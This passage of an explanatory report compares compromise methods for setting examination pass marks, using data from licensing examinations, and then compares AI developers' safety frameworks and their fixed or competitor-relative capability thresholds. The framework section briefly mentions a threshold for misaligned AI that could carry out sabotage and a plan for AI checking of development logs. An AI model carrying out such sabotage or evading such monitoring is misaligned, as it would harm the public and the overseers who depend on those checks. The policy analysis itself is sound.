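where d is half the ellipse's height. The examiners enlarge the ellipse until it just touches the failure curve, and the pass mark is the score at that point. The ellipse is narrow if the judge is sure of the score and flat if the judge is sure of the failure rate, so the point of contact usually stays closer to the ideal on whichever number the judge trusts more.

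To run the earlier numbers, take an ideal score of 65 and an ideal failure rate of 15%, with uncertainties of 5 marks and 10 points. Then r is 2 and r² is 4. At 65 marks 35% fail, and the failure rate drops by 2.4 points for each mark below that. An examiner can find the nearest point by calculating d² for each possible mark:

| Mark c | Failure rate f | 4 × (c − 65)² | (f − 15)² | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
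| 59 | 20.6% | 144 | 31.4 | 175.4 |
| 60 | 23.0% | 100 | 64.0 | 164.0 |
| 61 | 25.4% | 64 | 108.2 | 172.2 |
| 62 | 27.8% | 36 | 163.8 | 199.8 |

The best whole mark is 60. If the curve is straight in this region, the exact drop from the ideal score is s × g/(r² + s²), or 2.4 × 20/(4 + 5.76) = 4.9 marks. The pass mark is therefore 60.1, with 76.8% passing.

The next table compares this with Beuk's method, using the same numbers first as standard deviations and then as stated uncertainties.

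| Score | Pass rate | Beuk | De Gruijter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 60.5 (75.9% pass) | 60.1 (76.8% pass) |
| 2 | 10 | 62.3 (71.5% pass) | 63.4 (68.7% pass) |
| 5 | 1 | 57.3 (83.5% pass) | 56.7 (84.9% pass) |

The two rules never differ by much more than a mark here. The questions the examiners ask the judges can matter more. Suppose that the panel members who all copied last year's pass rate would each, if asked, have reported an uncertainty of 10 points about the pass rate and 5 marks about the score. Beuk's method gives 57.3, because it uses a standard deviation of 1, while De Gruijter's gives 60.1. If their uncertainty about the score were only 2 marks, De Gruijter's method would give 63.4, about 6 marks more than Beuk's.

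Korte considered De Gruijter's method too complex for the people who set standards or act on them. A spreadsheet now does the calculation, but the questions are still hard to answer. A judge who gives an "uncertainty" of 10 points for the failure rate may mean a range that almost certainly contains the right rate, or one that contains it about two times in three. This doesn't matter if the judge uses the word in the same way for the pass mark, because the formula uses only the ratio of the two uncertainties. Two judges with the same estimates and the same ratio therefore get the same pass mark, even if one is much less sure of both estimates.

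The questions also assume that the cut score and the failure rate have true values. Korte describes the judges' uncertainty as being about these "true values", but many specialists, as we saw, came to doubt that a true cut score exists. Judges who share this doubt can still answer by saying how far they would give way, though this makes the method a form of bargaining rather than estimation.

### Three rules for one curve

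In *A Preliminary Investigation of Three Compromise Methods for Establishing Cut-Off Scores*, written for the American testing organisation ETS, Mills and Melican (1987) described the methods of Beuk, De Gruijter and Hofstee and found all three promising. In all three methods, the candidates' results determine the failure curve, and the judges' answers are used only to choose a point on it.

| Method | What sets the trade-off | Which point on the curve |
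|---|---|---|
| Hofstee | The widths of the acceptable ranges | Where a line between two limits crosses it |
| Beuk | Disagreement between the judges | Where a line with no ends crosses it |
| De Gruijter | The judges' stated uncertainty | The point nearest to the ideal |

Hofstee's line and Beuk's can coincide. Suppose Hofstee's judges accept marks and failure rates within one standard deviation of the averages in the first Beuk example, which means 60 to 70 marks and 5% to 25% failing. Their line has the same centre and slope as Beuk's, so it crosses the curve at the same mark, 60.5. But Hofstee's line stops at the judges' limits. If the standard deviation of the judges' marks were 2, the acceptable marks would run from 63 to 67. At 63 marks 30.2% fail, which is more than the judges' limit of 25%, so Hofstee's method produces no pass mark. Beuk's line continues until it meets the curve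 at 62.3, and Hofstee's does too if it is extended under Korte's rule.

De Gruijter's rule, unlike Beuk's, takes account of how much each concession achieves. Under Beuk's rule, the panel gives up the same number of standard deviations on the score as on the pass rate, whatever the shape of the curve. Under De Gruijter's, the more candidates a lower mark would save, the more the panel gives up on the score. The two rules give the same mark when s equals r. In the first row of the comparison, s is 2.4 and r is 2, so De Gruijter's mark is slightly lower than Beuk's. In the second row, r is 5, and De Gruijter's mark is higher.

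This makes De Gruijter's rule the better one if the judges' numbers are estimates. As we saw earlier, if the standard deviation between years is D marks for difficulty and A marks for average ability, the pass mark should follow a share D²/(A² + D²) of any change in scores. De Gruijter's mark follows a share s²/(r² + s²). The two shares are equal if the judge's uncertainty about the score is D, which comes from not knowing how hard the paper is, and the uncertainty about the failure rate is s × A, which comes from not knowing how able the candidates are.

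With D = 6, A = 2 and s = 2.4, the uncertainties should be 6 marks and 4.8 percentage points. The pass mark from De Gruijter's ellipse then moves by 90% of a change in scores, which is the best share. With a straight line whose slope is the ratio of these uncertainties, it moves by only 75%. The typical error is 1.9 marks with the ellipse and 2.1 with the line, so an examining body that finds the line easier to explain loses little accuracy by using it.

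If the numbers are instead the positions of people who want different things, minimizing total error is no longer the obvious aim. Teachers who care about the standard and administrators who care about the failure rate may think it fairer for each side to concede the same amount, as they do under Beuk's rule.

The choice between Beuk's line and De Gruijter's ellipse matters only to the extent that the judges misjudge the test or the candidates. If 85% of candidates had reached 65 marks, the judges' point would have been on the curve, and both methods would have given a pass mark of 65, whatever the weights. Where the curve is straight, the difference between the two pass marks is proportional to the gap between the expected and actual pass rates. In the second row of the comparison, the gap is 20 percentage points and the difference is 1.1 marks. With a gap of 5 points, the difference would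 be 0.3 marks.

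## How the methods' results compare on real examinations

The Hofstee, Beuk and De Gruijter methods give nearly the same pass mark when the judges have a realistic idea of the test and the candidates. Researchers have run several methods on the same examination, often with the same judges, to find out how realistic judges are and how far a compromise mark is from the one an ordinary panel sets.

### Two Korean licensing examinations

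Radiological technologists in Korea need 60% of the marks in a licensing examination to qualify, however hard the paper is. In *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2018) tried four other ways of setting the pass mark. Six professors judged the 250 questions of the December 2016 examination, which 2,622 people had taken. They pictured a barely competent candidate as someone with one day's experience in the job. In the bookmark method, one of the four, judges go through the questions from easiest to hardest and mark the last one that such a candidate would probably get right.

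| Method | Pass mark | Candidates who would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff | 71.3% | 970 (37.0%) |
| Bookmark | 64.5% | 593 (22.6%) |
| Ebel | 62.2% | 532 (20.3%) |
| Hofstee | 62.0% | 532 (20.3%) |

The judges' Angoff estimates added up to a pass mark of 71.3%, which was above the highest they said they would accept when they answered Hofstee's questions later that day. The highest acceptable mark averaged 70%, and the lowest averaged 52.8%. Park and colleagues think the Angoff mark came out high because the judges had no information about how candidates had done on each question. They also point out that the people who write the questions aim at a pass mark of 60%. The judges may have had that figure in mind when they thought about the test as a whole, so a result of 62% may mostly reflect what everyone was used to. Whether 438 more candidates should have failed depends on which of their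 two answers the judges would keep. In a survey at the end of the day, most judges chose Ebel's method as the most suitable for the examination. Its mark was close to Hofstee's, but more judges chose Angoff's method than Hofstee's.

Park and colleagues also present correlations between the methods' pass and fail decisions as evidence of reliability, such as 0.658 between Ebel's method and Angoff's. These correlations add no information beyond the failure rates, because all the methods divide the same ranking of candidates, so anyone who fails at the lower mark also fails at the higher one. If the failure rates are p and q, with p the lower, the correlation is √[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]. These two methods' failure rates, 20.3% and 37.0%, give a correlation of 0.66.

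Korea's medical licensing examination has the same 60% rule. In *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* (2022), Kim, Kang and Park report that 14 doctors spent 800 minutes judging a 320-question paper that 3,305 candidates had taken a week earlier. They used the yes/no version of the Angoff method, which replaces percentage estimates with yes/no answers. From the second round on, they saw the group's previous pass mark and the resulting pass rate before voting. They also answered Hofstee's questions twice.

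| Step, in order | Pass mark out of 320 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstee, before the ratings | 208 | 7.9% |
| Angoff, round 1 | 217 | 11.8% |
| Angoff, round 2 | 206 | 7.1% |
| Hofstee, repeated | 204 | 6.7% |
| Angoff, round 3 | 200 | 5.4% |
| Angoff, round 4 | 199 | 5.2% |
| Angoff, round 5 | 198 | 4.9% |
| Existing 60% rule | 192 | 3.4% |

Kim and colleagues compare the final Angoff mark of 198 with the Hofstee mark of 204, and conclude that a licensing body could use either method independently. The gap is under 2% of the total marks, though about 60 candidates who passed at 198 would have failed at 204. But the two marks come from different stages. When the judges last answered Hofstee's questions, their Angoff mark was still 206, 2 marks above the Hofstee mark. The Hofstee mark might have fallen further if they had answered again at the end.

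The Angoff mark fell by 19 between the first round and the last, three times the final gap between the methods. The largest drop came just after the judges learned that their first mark would fail 11.8% of candidates. They had also discussed the questions between the two marks, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to learning the failure rate. Still, concern about failures could influence this "absolute" method too, although the method has no rule for how much that concern should count.

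The standard deviation of the judges' marks fell from about 17 to 3 over the five rounds. Kim and colleagues treat such convergence as a reason to trust the result, but judges who discuss the same questions and see the same pass rates tend to converge whether or not they are moving towards a better mark.

In both Korean studies, the Hofstee mark was close to the middle of the range that the judges would accept. For the technologists, the mark was 62.0% and the middle of the range was 61.4%. For the doctors, the mark was 63.8% and the middle was 63.7%, based on the judges' second set of answers. The failure curve therefore crossed Hofstee's line near its centre, so the judges' views on marks and failure rates fitted the actual results well. Beuk's or De Gruijter's method would probably have given similar marks from the same averages.

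The doctors may not have needed much foresight, though, because the lowest failure rate they would accept averaged 3.43%, and 3.4% of candidates had just failed under the existing rule.

### When the compromise is stricter than the panel

Data from 15 standard settings confirm that Hofstee's and Beuk's methods usually give similar marks. The comparison used two versions of each method. In one, the judges said directly what percentage of marks a candidate should need. In the other, the percentage came from their Angoff ratings, and they answered separate questions only about the pass rate. The marks were about 2% lower with the Angoff ratings, which suggests that judges tended to ask for higher marks when they thought about the test as a whole, whereas the Korean technologists' judges had asked for lower ones.

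The choice of version also affected how much weight Beuk's method gave to the score and how often Hofstee's line did not cross the failure curve. Reporting only that a panel "used the Hofstee method" therefore omits an important detail, namely which version it used.

Both compromise methods often gave higher pass marks and lower pass rates than the Angoff method alone. This is a problem for examiners who use Beuk's method to lower the pass mark when a panel expects too much of beginners. The pass mark can rise because more candidates would pass at the Angoff mark than the judges expected, or because the judges give a higher percentage when asked directly for a pass mark than their Angoff ratings imply.

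The Hofstee pass mark was 9 percentage points below the Angoff mark for the Korean technologists and 2 points above it for the doctors, so no general correction, such as "take off 5 marks", would turn an Angoff mark into a compromise mark.

### Similar marks and very different failure rates

Korte compared the methods on American graduation tests, where far more candidates were close to the pass mark than in the Korean medical examination. Korte also set marks in the usual way, without any limits on the failure rate, from three of the four sources used for Hofstee's score bounds (all except the direct questions). Here are the lowest and highest marks from the three sources, with the share of ninth-graders who would fail:

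| | Usual methods | Hofstee with bounds from the same sources |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 18 to 24 (34% to 63% fail) | 18 to 21 (34% to 47% fail) |
| Mathematics | 26 to 44 (31% to 90% fail) | 27 to 38 (36% to 72% fail) |
| Reference skills | 27 to 37 (22% to 56% fail) | 31 to 35 (35% to 47% fail) |

Hofstee's method brought the marks closer together on all three tests, partly because a Hofstee mark moves by only part of any change in the score bounds. Even so, a pupil's chance of failing mathematics could double depending on where the bounds came from. Korte had hoped that a compromise method would reduce the effect of the choice of method on pupils, but was disappointed and wondered whether it had any advantage beyond appeasing both sides.

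Korte nevertheless described the pass marks as statistically similar, because their margins of error usually overlapped. In the group that first tried out the mathematics test, 35% failed at a pass mark of 28 and 73% at a pass mark of 38. Korte gave an 80% probability that the 95% margins around these two pass marks would overlap. But the margins came from the imprecision of a single pupil's score. They help in judging whether a pupil who scored 30 is really better than one who scored 27, but they don't make two pass marks equivalent, because raising the pass mark changes the result of every pupil who scored in between.

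### Evidence from outside the panel

Guidance on evaluating pass marks often recommends trying several methods, but *Using the results of multiple standard setting methods to inform policy* (2017) points out that the methods will probably disagree and that there is no true cut score to check them against.

When methods agree, the pass mark depends less on the choice of method. If a separate panel also arrives at a similar mark, it depends less on which judges were chosen. A comparison can also show that a mark would fail an implausible share of well-trained candidates. But methods can agree because all the judges share a mistaken idea of competence, and an examination can have a plausible failure rate while passing and failing the wrong people.

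Evidence from outside the panel can rule out some marks. Korte compared the mathematics marks with the teachers' classification of the pupils as masters or non-masters of the skills:

| Pass mark | Non-masters who passed | Masters who failed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 25% | 13% |
| 28 | 17% | 17% |
| 33 | 4% | 34% |
| 38 | 0% | 55% |
| 44 | 0% | 78% |

The Angoff panel's mark was 44, which would have failed more than three-quarters of the pupils whom teachers considered competent. Even Hofstee's method, with bounds from the panel's ratings, gave 38, which would have failed over half of these pupils. Either the teachers were too generous or these marks were too high for a graduation test. The table is less useful for choosing between 26 and 28, because teachers classed few pupils as non-masters. Both marks were also based on the teachers' classification, so it isn't an independent check on either.

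More objective evidence would not remove the kind of choice Glass described. O'Neill, Marks and Reynolds note in *Re-Evaluating the NCLEX-RN Passing Standard* (2005) that even if a procedure related nurses' test scores to their probability of making a clinical error, somebody would still have to decide what probability is acceptable.

### How licensing bodies use compromise methods

Park and colleagues recommend that Korea set the technologists' mark with the Angoff or Ebel method and then use Hofstee's to check whether the mark and the failure rate are acceptable. The Medical Council of Canada already does something similar. For its 2025 review of the MCCQE Part I, which Canadian students take at the end of medical school, 23 doctors set the mark with the bookmark method and also answered Hofstee's questions. The council calls this a "reality check" and notes that examiners don't usually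 rely on Hofstee's method alone.

Both methods gave a mark of 0.74 on the Rasch scale of ability, at which 8.3% of 2,734 Canadian graduates taking the examination for the first time would fail. The match is not independent evidence for that mark, because the same doctors supplied both sets of answers and had a chance to reconcile them. In the first round, their bookmarks gave a mark of 0.58, at which 3.7% would have failed. The lowest failure rate they said they would accept was 6%. They then saw these results, together with failure rates of 5.7% to 6.9% from earlier years, and raised the mark in the second round. The check may have worked as intended by showing the doctors that their first mark was inconsistent with their other views.

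To test whether another panel would have reached a similar mark, the council also divided the doctors into two matched groups in separate rooms. Their final marks were 0.71 and 0.77. Judging by the failure rates at marks of 0.58 and 0.74, that difference would change the share of first-time Canadian candidates who fail by a little under 2 percentage points. The groups were not fully independent, because they had discussed the first round together.

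The result of the check depended on which candidates were counted. The doctors accepted failure rates between 5% and 14%, and the council compared these limits with the results of Canadian graduates sitting the examination for the first time. Among all candidates, 30.7% would fail at the same mark. If the council had applied the limits to everyone, Hofstee's method would have given a lower mark, or none at all if its line had not crossed the curve of failure rates. A panel therefore needs to know which candidates its limits will apply to.

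A committee approved the mark, which became 439 on the scale that candidates see. According to the Medical Council of Canada's notice to candidates, *April 9 to May 21, 2025, MCCQE Part I final results* (2025), the mark applies to that session and all later ones until the next review. The April candidates' results could influence their own pass mark because the doctors saw the failure rates, but the mark stays fixed for later candidates, however well they do.

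In the United States, compromise methods are one of several sources of advice on the standard for the NCLEX-RN, the licensing examination for registered nurses. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which runs the examination, reviews the standard every three years. In the review that O'Neill and colleagues describe, nine nurses rated 300 questions by the Angoff method and then estimated what percentage of first-time, American-educated candidates were not competent to practise. This estimate reflected the nurses' beliefs about the candidates, not how many failures they would tolerate. The organisers combined the ratings and the estimates with Beuk's method.

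The panel's results were confidential, so O'Neill and colleagues published invented results that resemble the real ones, alongside pass rates calculated from real candidates' scores. In their example, the Angoff pass mark is 175 out of 300 questions, and 67.0% of first-time, American-educated candidates would pass. Beuk's method lowers the mark to 166, and 78.2% would pass.

The board of directors also considered past pass rates and surveys of employers and nursing schools. It raised the actual standard slightly, from −0.35 to −0.28 on the ability scale, because newly qualified nurses were looking after sicker patients than before. The expected pass rate for the same group fell from 87.4% to 84.0%. If the invented figures are close to the real ones, the board's standard was more lenient than either the panel's or the compromise. In the first three months, 88.5% of this group passed, compared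 with 90.1% in the same months a year earlier.

NCSBN's candidate page, *Passing Standard*, still lists "statistical result compromise procedures" as an addition to the judges' absolute standard, but the board makes the final decision.

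## How AI safety frameworks use fixed and relative thresholds

A licensing body usually asks one group to recommend a pass mark and another to adopt it. AI developers mostly propose and adopt their own thresholds. They also test their own models against them and can change the wording between models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted 13 organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds beyond competitors' models.

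The rules differ mainly in what the developer compares a new model with. The comparison can be with an ability described in words, the tools or models of some past year, the models available now, or another developer's safeguards. Most frameworks use more than one of these.

### Described abilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".

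OpenAI applied this threshold to a model called Astra in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The definition did not depend on other companies' models, so Astra would still have been Critical if a competitor had released an equally capable model in July.

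A developer can still rewrite a fixed rule. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after Astra came close to the threshold. On 28 September, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Safety cases are structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify the guidelines. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out protections for each stage from research to public release.

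Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Stated comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use one | None |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team | The best AI models of 2023 |
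| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | None |
| Automated research and development | Replace all the company's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Human researchers, or progress without much help from AI |

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends on how people use a model as well as on its capability. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so a model could cross it by getting more access without becoming more capable. This partly answers the objection that capability thresholds leave out how models are used.

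The threshold for known weapons doesn't give a baseline for measuring "help". A developer that compared a model with a search engine would get a different answer from one that compared it with last month's models.

### Frozen reference groups

Several clauses fix the baseline by naming a year. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". That was before ChatGPT, so the baseline is close to a world without modern AI. OpenAI also uses a dated comparison to decide which dangers to track. The framework requires the harm to be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with existing tools (for example, those available in 2021).

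Anthropic's baseline date is later. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a small number of specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide. A footnote gives "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of what "otherwise" means. Those models could already answer many scientific questions, so a new model has to add more to cross this threshold than it would with a 2021 baseline. Because the footnote begins with "E.g.", Anthropic has some room to choose another baseline.

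Like California's 50th percentile, these thresholds are set by comparison and then stay fixed. Testing against them gets harder over time, however, because a trial needs a comparison group that works without newer AI.

For AI research, the frozen baseline can be a rate of progress. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. It reaches the High level if its effect is like giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with the researchers' own 2024 baseline.

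Anthropic sets its threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, which it defines as two years' normal progress in one year. Such progress multiplies from year to year, so if computing power and better algorithms together normally make AI development 9 times as effective in a year, a doubled rate would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective, not 18.

The doubling also has to hold against both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Progress can double against the first rate but not the second. Suppose the fastest past rate was ninefold a year, but progress without AI would have slowed to threefold a year. If AI help keeps the rate at ninefold, progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, because two years of threefold progress (3 × 3 = 9) happen in one, but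 it is no faster than before. Anthropic revised the threshold in version 3.4 to make clear that this case doesn't count, since the threshold is meant to detect progress that reinforces itself and speeds up.

So a frozen baseline keeps only part of the rule constant. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund quote the February 2026 wording, under which a model reached the threshold by compressing "two years of 2018-2024 AI progress into a single year". Five months later, Anthropic had replaced the dates with the two baselines and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

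According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, while the evaluation group METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

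On 10 November, Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The policy allows this because the rule applies if the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected, and that a day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Such a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check than a test score.

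### Models available now

In the frameworks they published in February 2025, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compared a model with whatever else people could use at the time. Williams and colleagues quote the wording of all three.

Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. A model reaches the critical threshold if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this definition would make a model critical if it were the only one that could guide a terrorist group through making a pathogen. If another company then released an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards, the attack could happen without either one, so neither would be critical, although the danger would be at least as great as before. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in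 practice.

Microsoft considers the help a model gives "over and above currently available tools and information, including currently available open-weights models". The reference group is explicit, and "currently" means it changes with each release. Other companies' closed models could also count as available tools, but open-weight models are the clearest case because users run them on their own machines and the developer can't withdraw them.

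In Amazon's framework, a model reaches a threshold if it could help an attacker materially more than "other publicly available research or existing tools" would. This test applies to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to cyberattacks. Amazon gives internet search as an example of such a tool, but publicly available AI models are existing tools too. If Amazon counts these models, its thresholds rise as the models improve. If it doesn't, the thresholds are close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

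To see how much the choice can matter, suppose novices take a 100-question test about making a known pathogen, with various kinds of help. The developer regards a gain of 20 marks as material, and the novices score 65 with the new model.

| What the novices would otherwise use | Their score | Gain from the new model | Crosses the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 25 | 40 | Yes |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 35 | 30 | Yes |
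| Best open-weight model now | 55 | 10 | No |
| Best model of any kind now | 62 | 3 | No |

The developer would get the same test result in all four cases. A year earlier, when the best open-weight model might have brought novices to 40, the new model would have crossed the threshold in the third row as well.

### A competitor's safeguards

Some clauses come into play only after a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a section called "Marginal risk", which covers the case where another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models, on three conditions:

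- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to back this up.

Suppose a competitor's model can help a novice make a biological weapon and refuses only the crudest requests. OpenAI's own model would still be rated High. The company could, for example, drop an expensive monitoring system, but it would have to keep safeguards stronger than the competitor's filter and tell the public about the change.

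Competitors also figure in a less conspicuous part of the framework. To judge whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that decides whether to recommend a release, weighs how capable the model is, what harm it could do, how well the safeguards work, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To assess that baseline, the group reviews other developers' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. The three conditions don't appear in this part of the framework. If the group judged safeguards sufficient partly because other models were already out, it is unclear whether that would count as an adjustment that OpenAI has to announce.

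Google DeepMind's clause concerns security, meaning the protection of a model's weights from theft. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the recommended security level may change if a model lacks capabilities "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". A thief who could more easily get a similarly capable model elsewhere has little reason to attack the better-protected one. The company may also adjust the level if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

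This clause is narrower than what Google DeepMind had written seven months earlier. According to Williams and colleagues, the first version of the framework, in 2024, did not mention competitors, and the second, in February 2025, stated that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind removed that sentence in September but kept the view that some measures have much less value to society unless the whole industry takes them.

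### Raising the threshold or relaxing the safeguards

The clauses on available models and those on competitors' safeguards can both leave a capable model with weaker protection than it would have had if judged on its own, though they do so at different points.

| Clause | If other models catch up, the threshold | If other models catch up, the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High biological threshold (2021 tools) | Stays | Stay, unless another clause applies |
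| Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold (2023 models) | Stays | Stay |
| Meta's "uniquely enable" | Rises | No longer required below it |
| Microsoft's open-weight comparison | Rises | No longer required below it |
| Amazon's "existing tools" | Rises, if these include AI models | No longer required below it |
| Google DeepMind's security clause | Stays | Security may be weaker |
| OpenAI's marginal-risk clause | Stays | May be weaker, if the competitor's are |

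If the threshold rises, the developer never classifies the model as dangerous, so the framework requires no safeguard and the developer doesn't have to explain leaving one out. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause requires the developer to first admit that its model can do serious harm and then give reasons for protecting it less. That leaves a public record, and the other developer's safeguards set a minimum.

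Raising a capability threshold is like raising the pass mark in an examination, whereas relaxing the safeguards is like keeping the same pass mark but changing the consequences of reaching it. Someone who saw only the list of candidates above the mark would not notice that the mark had been raised or that some candidates had been removed as a result.

The two comparisons also require different evidence. To use its marginal-risk clause, OpenAI has to establish how capable another developer's model is and how well that developer protects it. A comparison like Microsoft's mainly requires test results for models that anyone can download.

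### Anthropic's change from lowering to matching

Anthropic has changed how its policy uses the comparison with competitors more than any other developer has. Williams and colleagues found only a narrow exception in the original policy of September 2023. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

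Version 2.0, in October 2024, broadened this, and the broader clause remained in version 2.2 of May 2025. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Its stated reason was that the additional risk from Anthropic would be small. If it lowered them, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

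The clause was in a footnote, and many people read the policy as a firm promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund point out that the footnote had made all the commitments conditional in principle. They also describe Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could require very costly measures or a pause.

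Until version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if others fell short. It now begins with a more modest set that it plans to maintain whatever others do, and adopts stronger ones if competitors have them or if it is clearly ahead. The most demanding measures became recommendations for the whole industry. One is RAND Security Level 4, a standard for protecting model weights against theft by states. Anthropic kept the protections it already had.

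An appendix to version 3.4 sets out three scenarios:

| Scenario | Evidence needed | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary while it keeps a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
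| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

All three can only make Anthropic's safeguards stronger. The reference group still matters, because one competitor can be enough to rule out both scenarios that require a delay. Suppose three competitors have highly capable models, and two of them have excellent safeguards while the third has poor ones. Anthropic isn't alone in the lead, and not all its competitors can show that the risk is contained. So it hasn't committed to waiting until it matches the two careful companies, though it would still try to adopt any of their methods that were not too burdensome.

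*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy, says the most likely situation is that Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with worse safety measures. It predicts that Anthropic would then go ahead if the company thought its own safeguards were sufficiently better. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the scenarios don't cover, but this leaves the decision open.

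In that situation, under the clause in version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to decide to lower its required safeguards, acknowledge the overall risk and make its case to the government. Under the new policy, it can carry out its own plan for the threshold without lowering its required safeguards, because the policy never required it to adopt the stronger measures unilaterally. The plan includes logging all critical AI development work and having AI check the logs for threats, but not the industry-wide security standard.

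Separate rules apply when Anthropic defends a decision by comparing itself with others. If it judges that the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and relies partly on its marginal contribution being small, it must publish:

- an account of how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- the part this comparison played in its assessment
- the benefits of going ahead
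- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can normally approve the report alone. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total. Readers should therefore be able to see both the absolute risk and the added risk, which a threshold like Meta's doesn't make possible.

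The November announcement makes the appendix relevant in practice. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The company has now said that it meets that threshold, but it based this on future models, so it may not have a highly capable model yet. The scenario in which Anthropic leads could already apply, because it covers a model that the company "will imminently develop", but it would also require clear evidence that no competitor is close.

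### The European rules

The EU's AI Act includes a relative threshold. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include models with high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition doesn't specify a year or a task, and the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve. A model that would have met it in 2024 might not meet it if released today. The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds a fixed amount.

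A relative definition puts the heaviest duties on the most advanced developers, whatever their models can do. The best models would meet the definition even if all models were harmless. If all were dangerous, a model well behind the best could still fall outside it, just as a relative pass mark can let an unsafe doctor qualify because they are safer than the other candidates.

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code lets a provider class a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk by comparing it with a safe reference model. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests of capability, and there must be no known difference between the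 two that would raise the risk. The provider then doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk.

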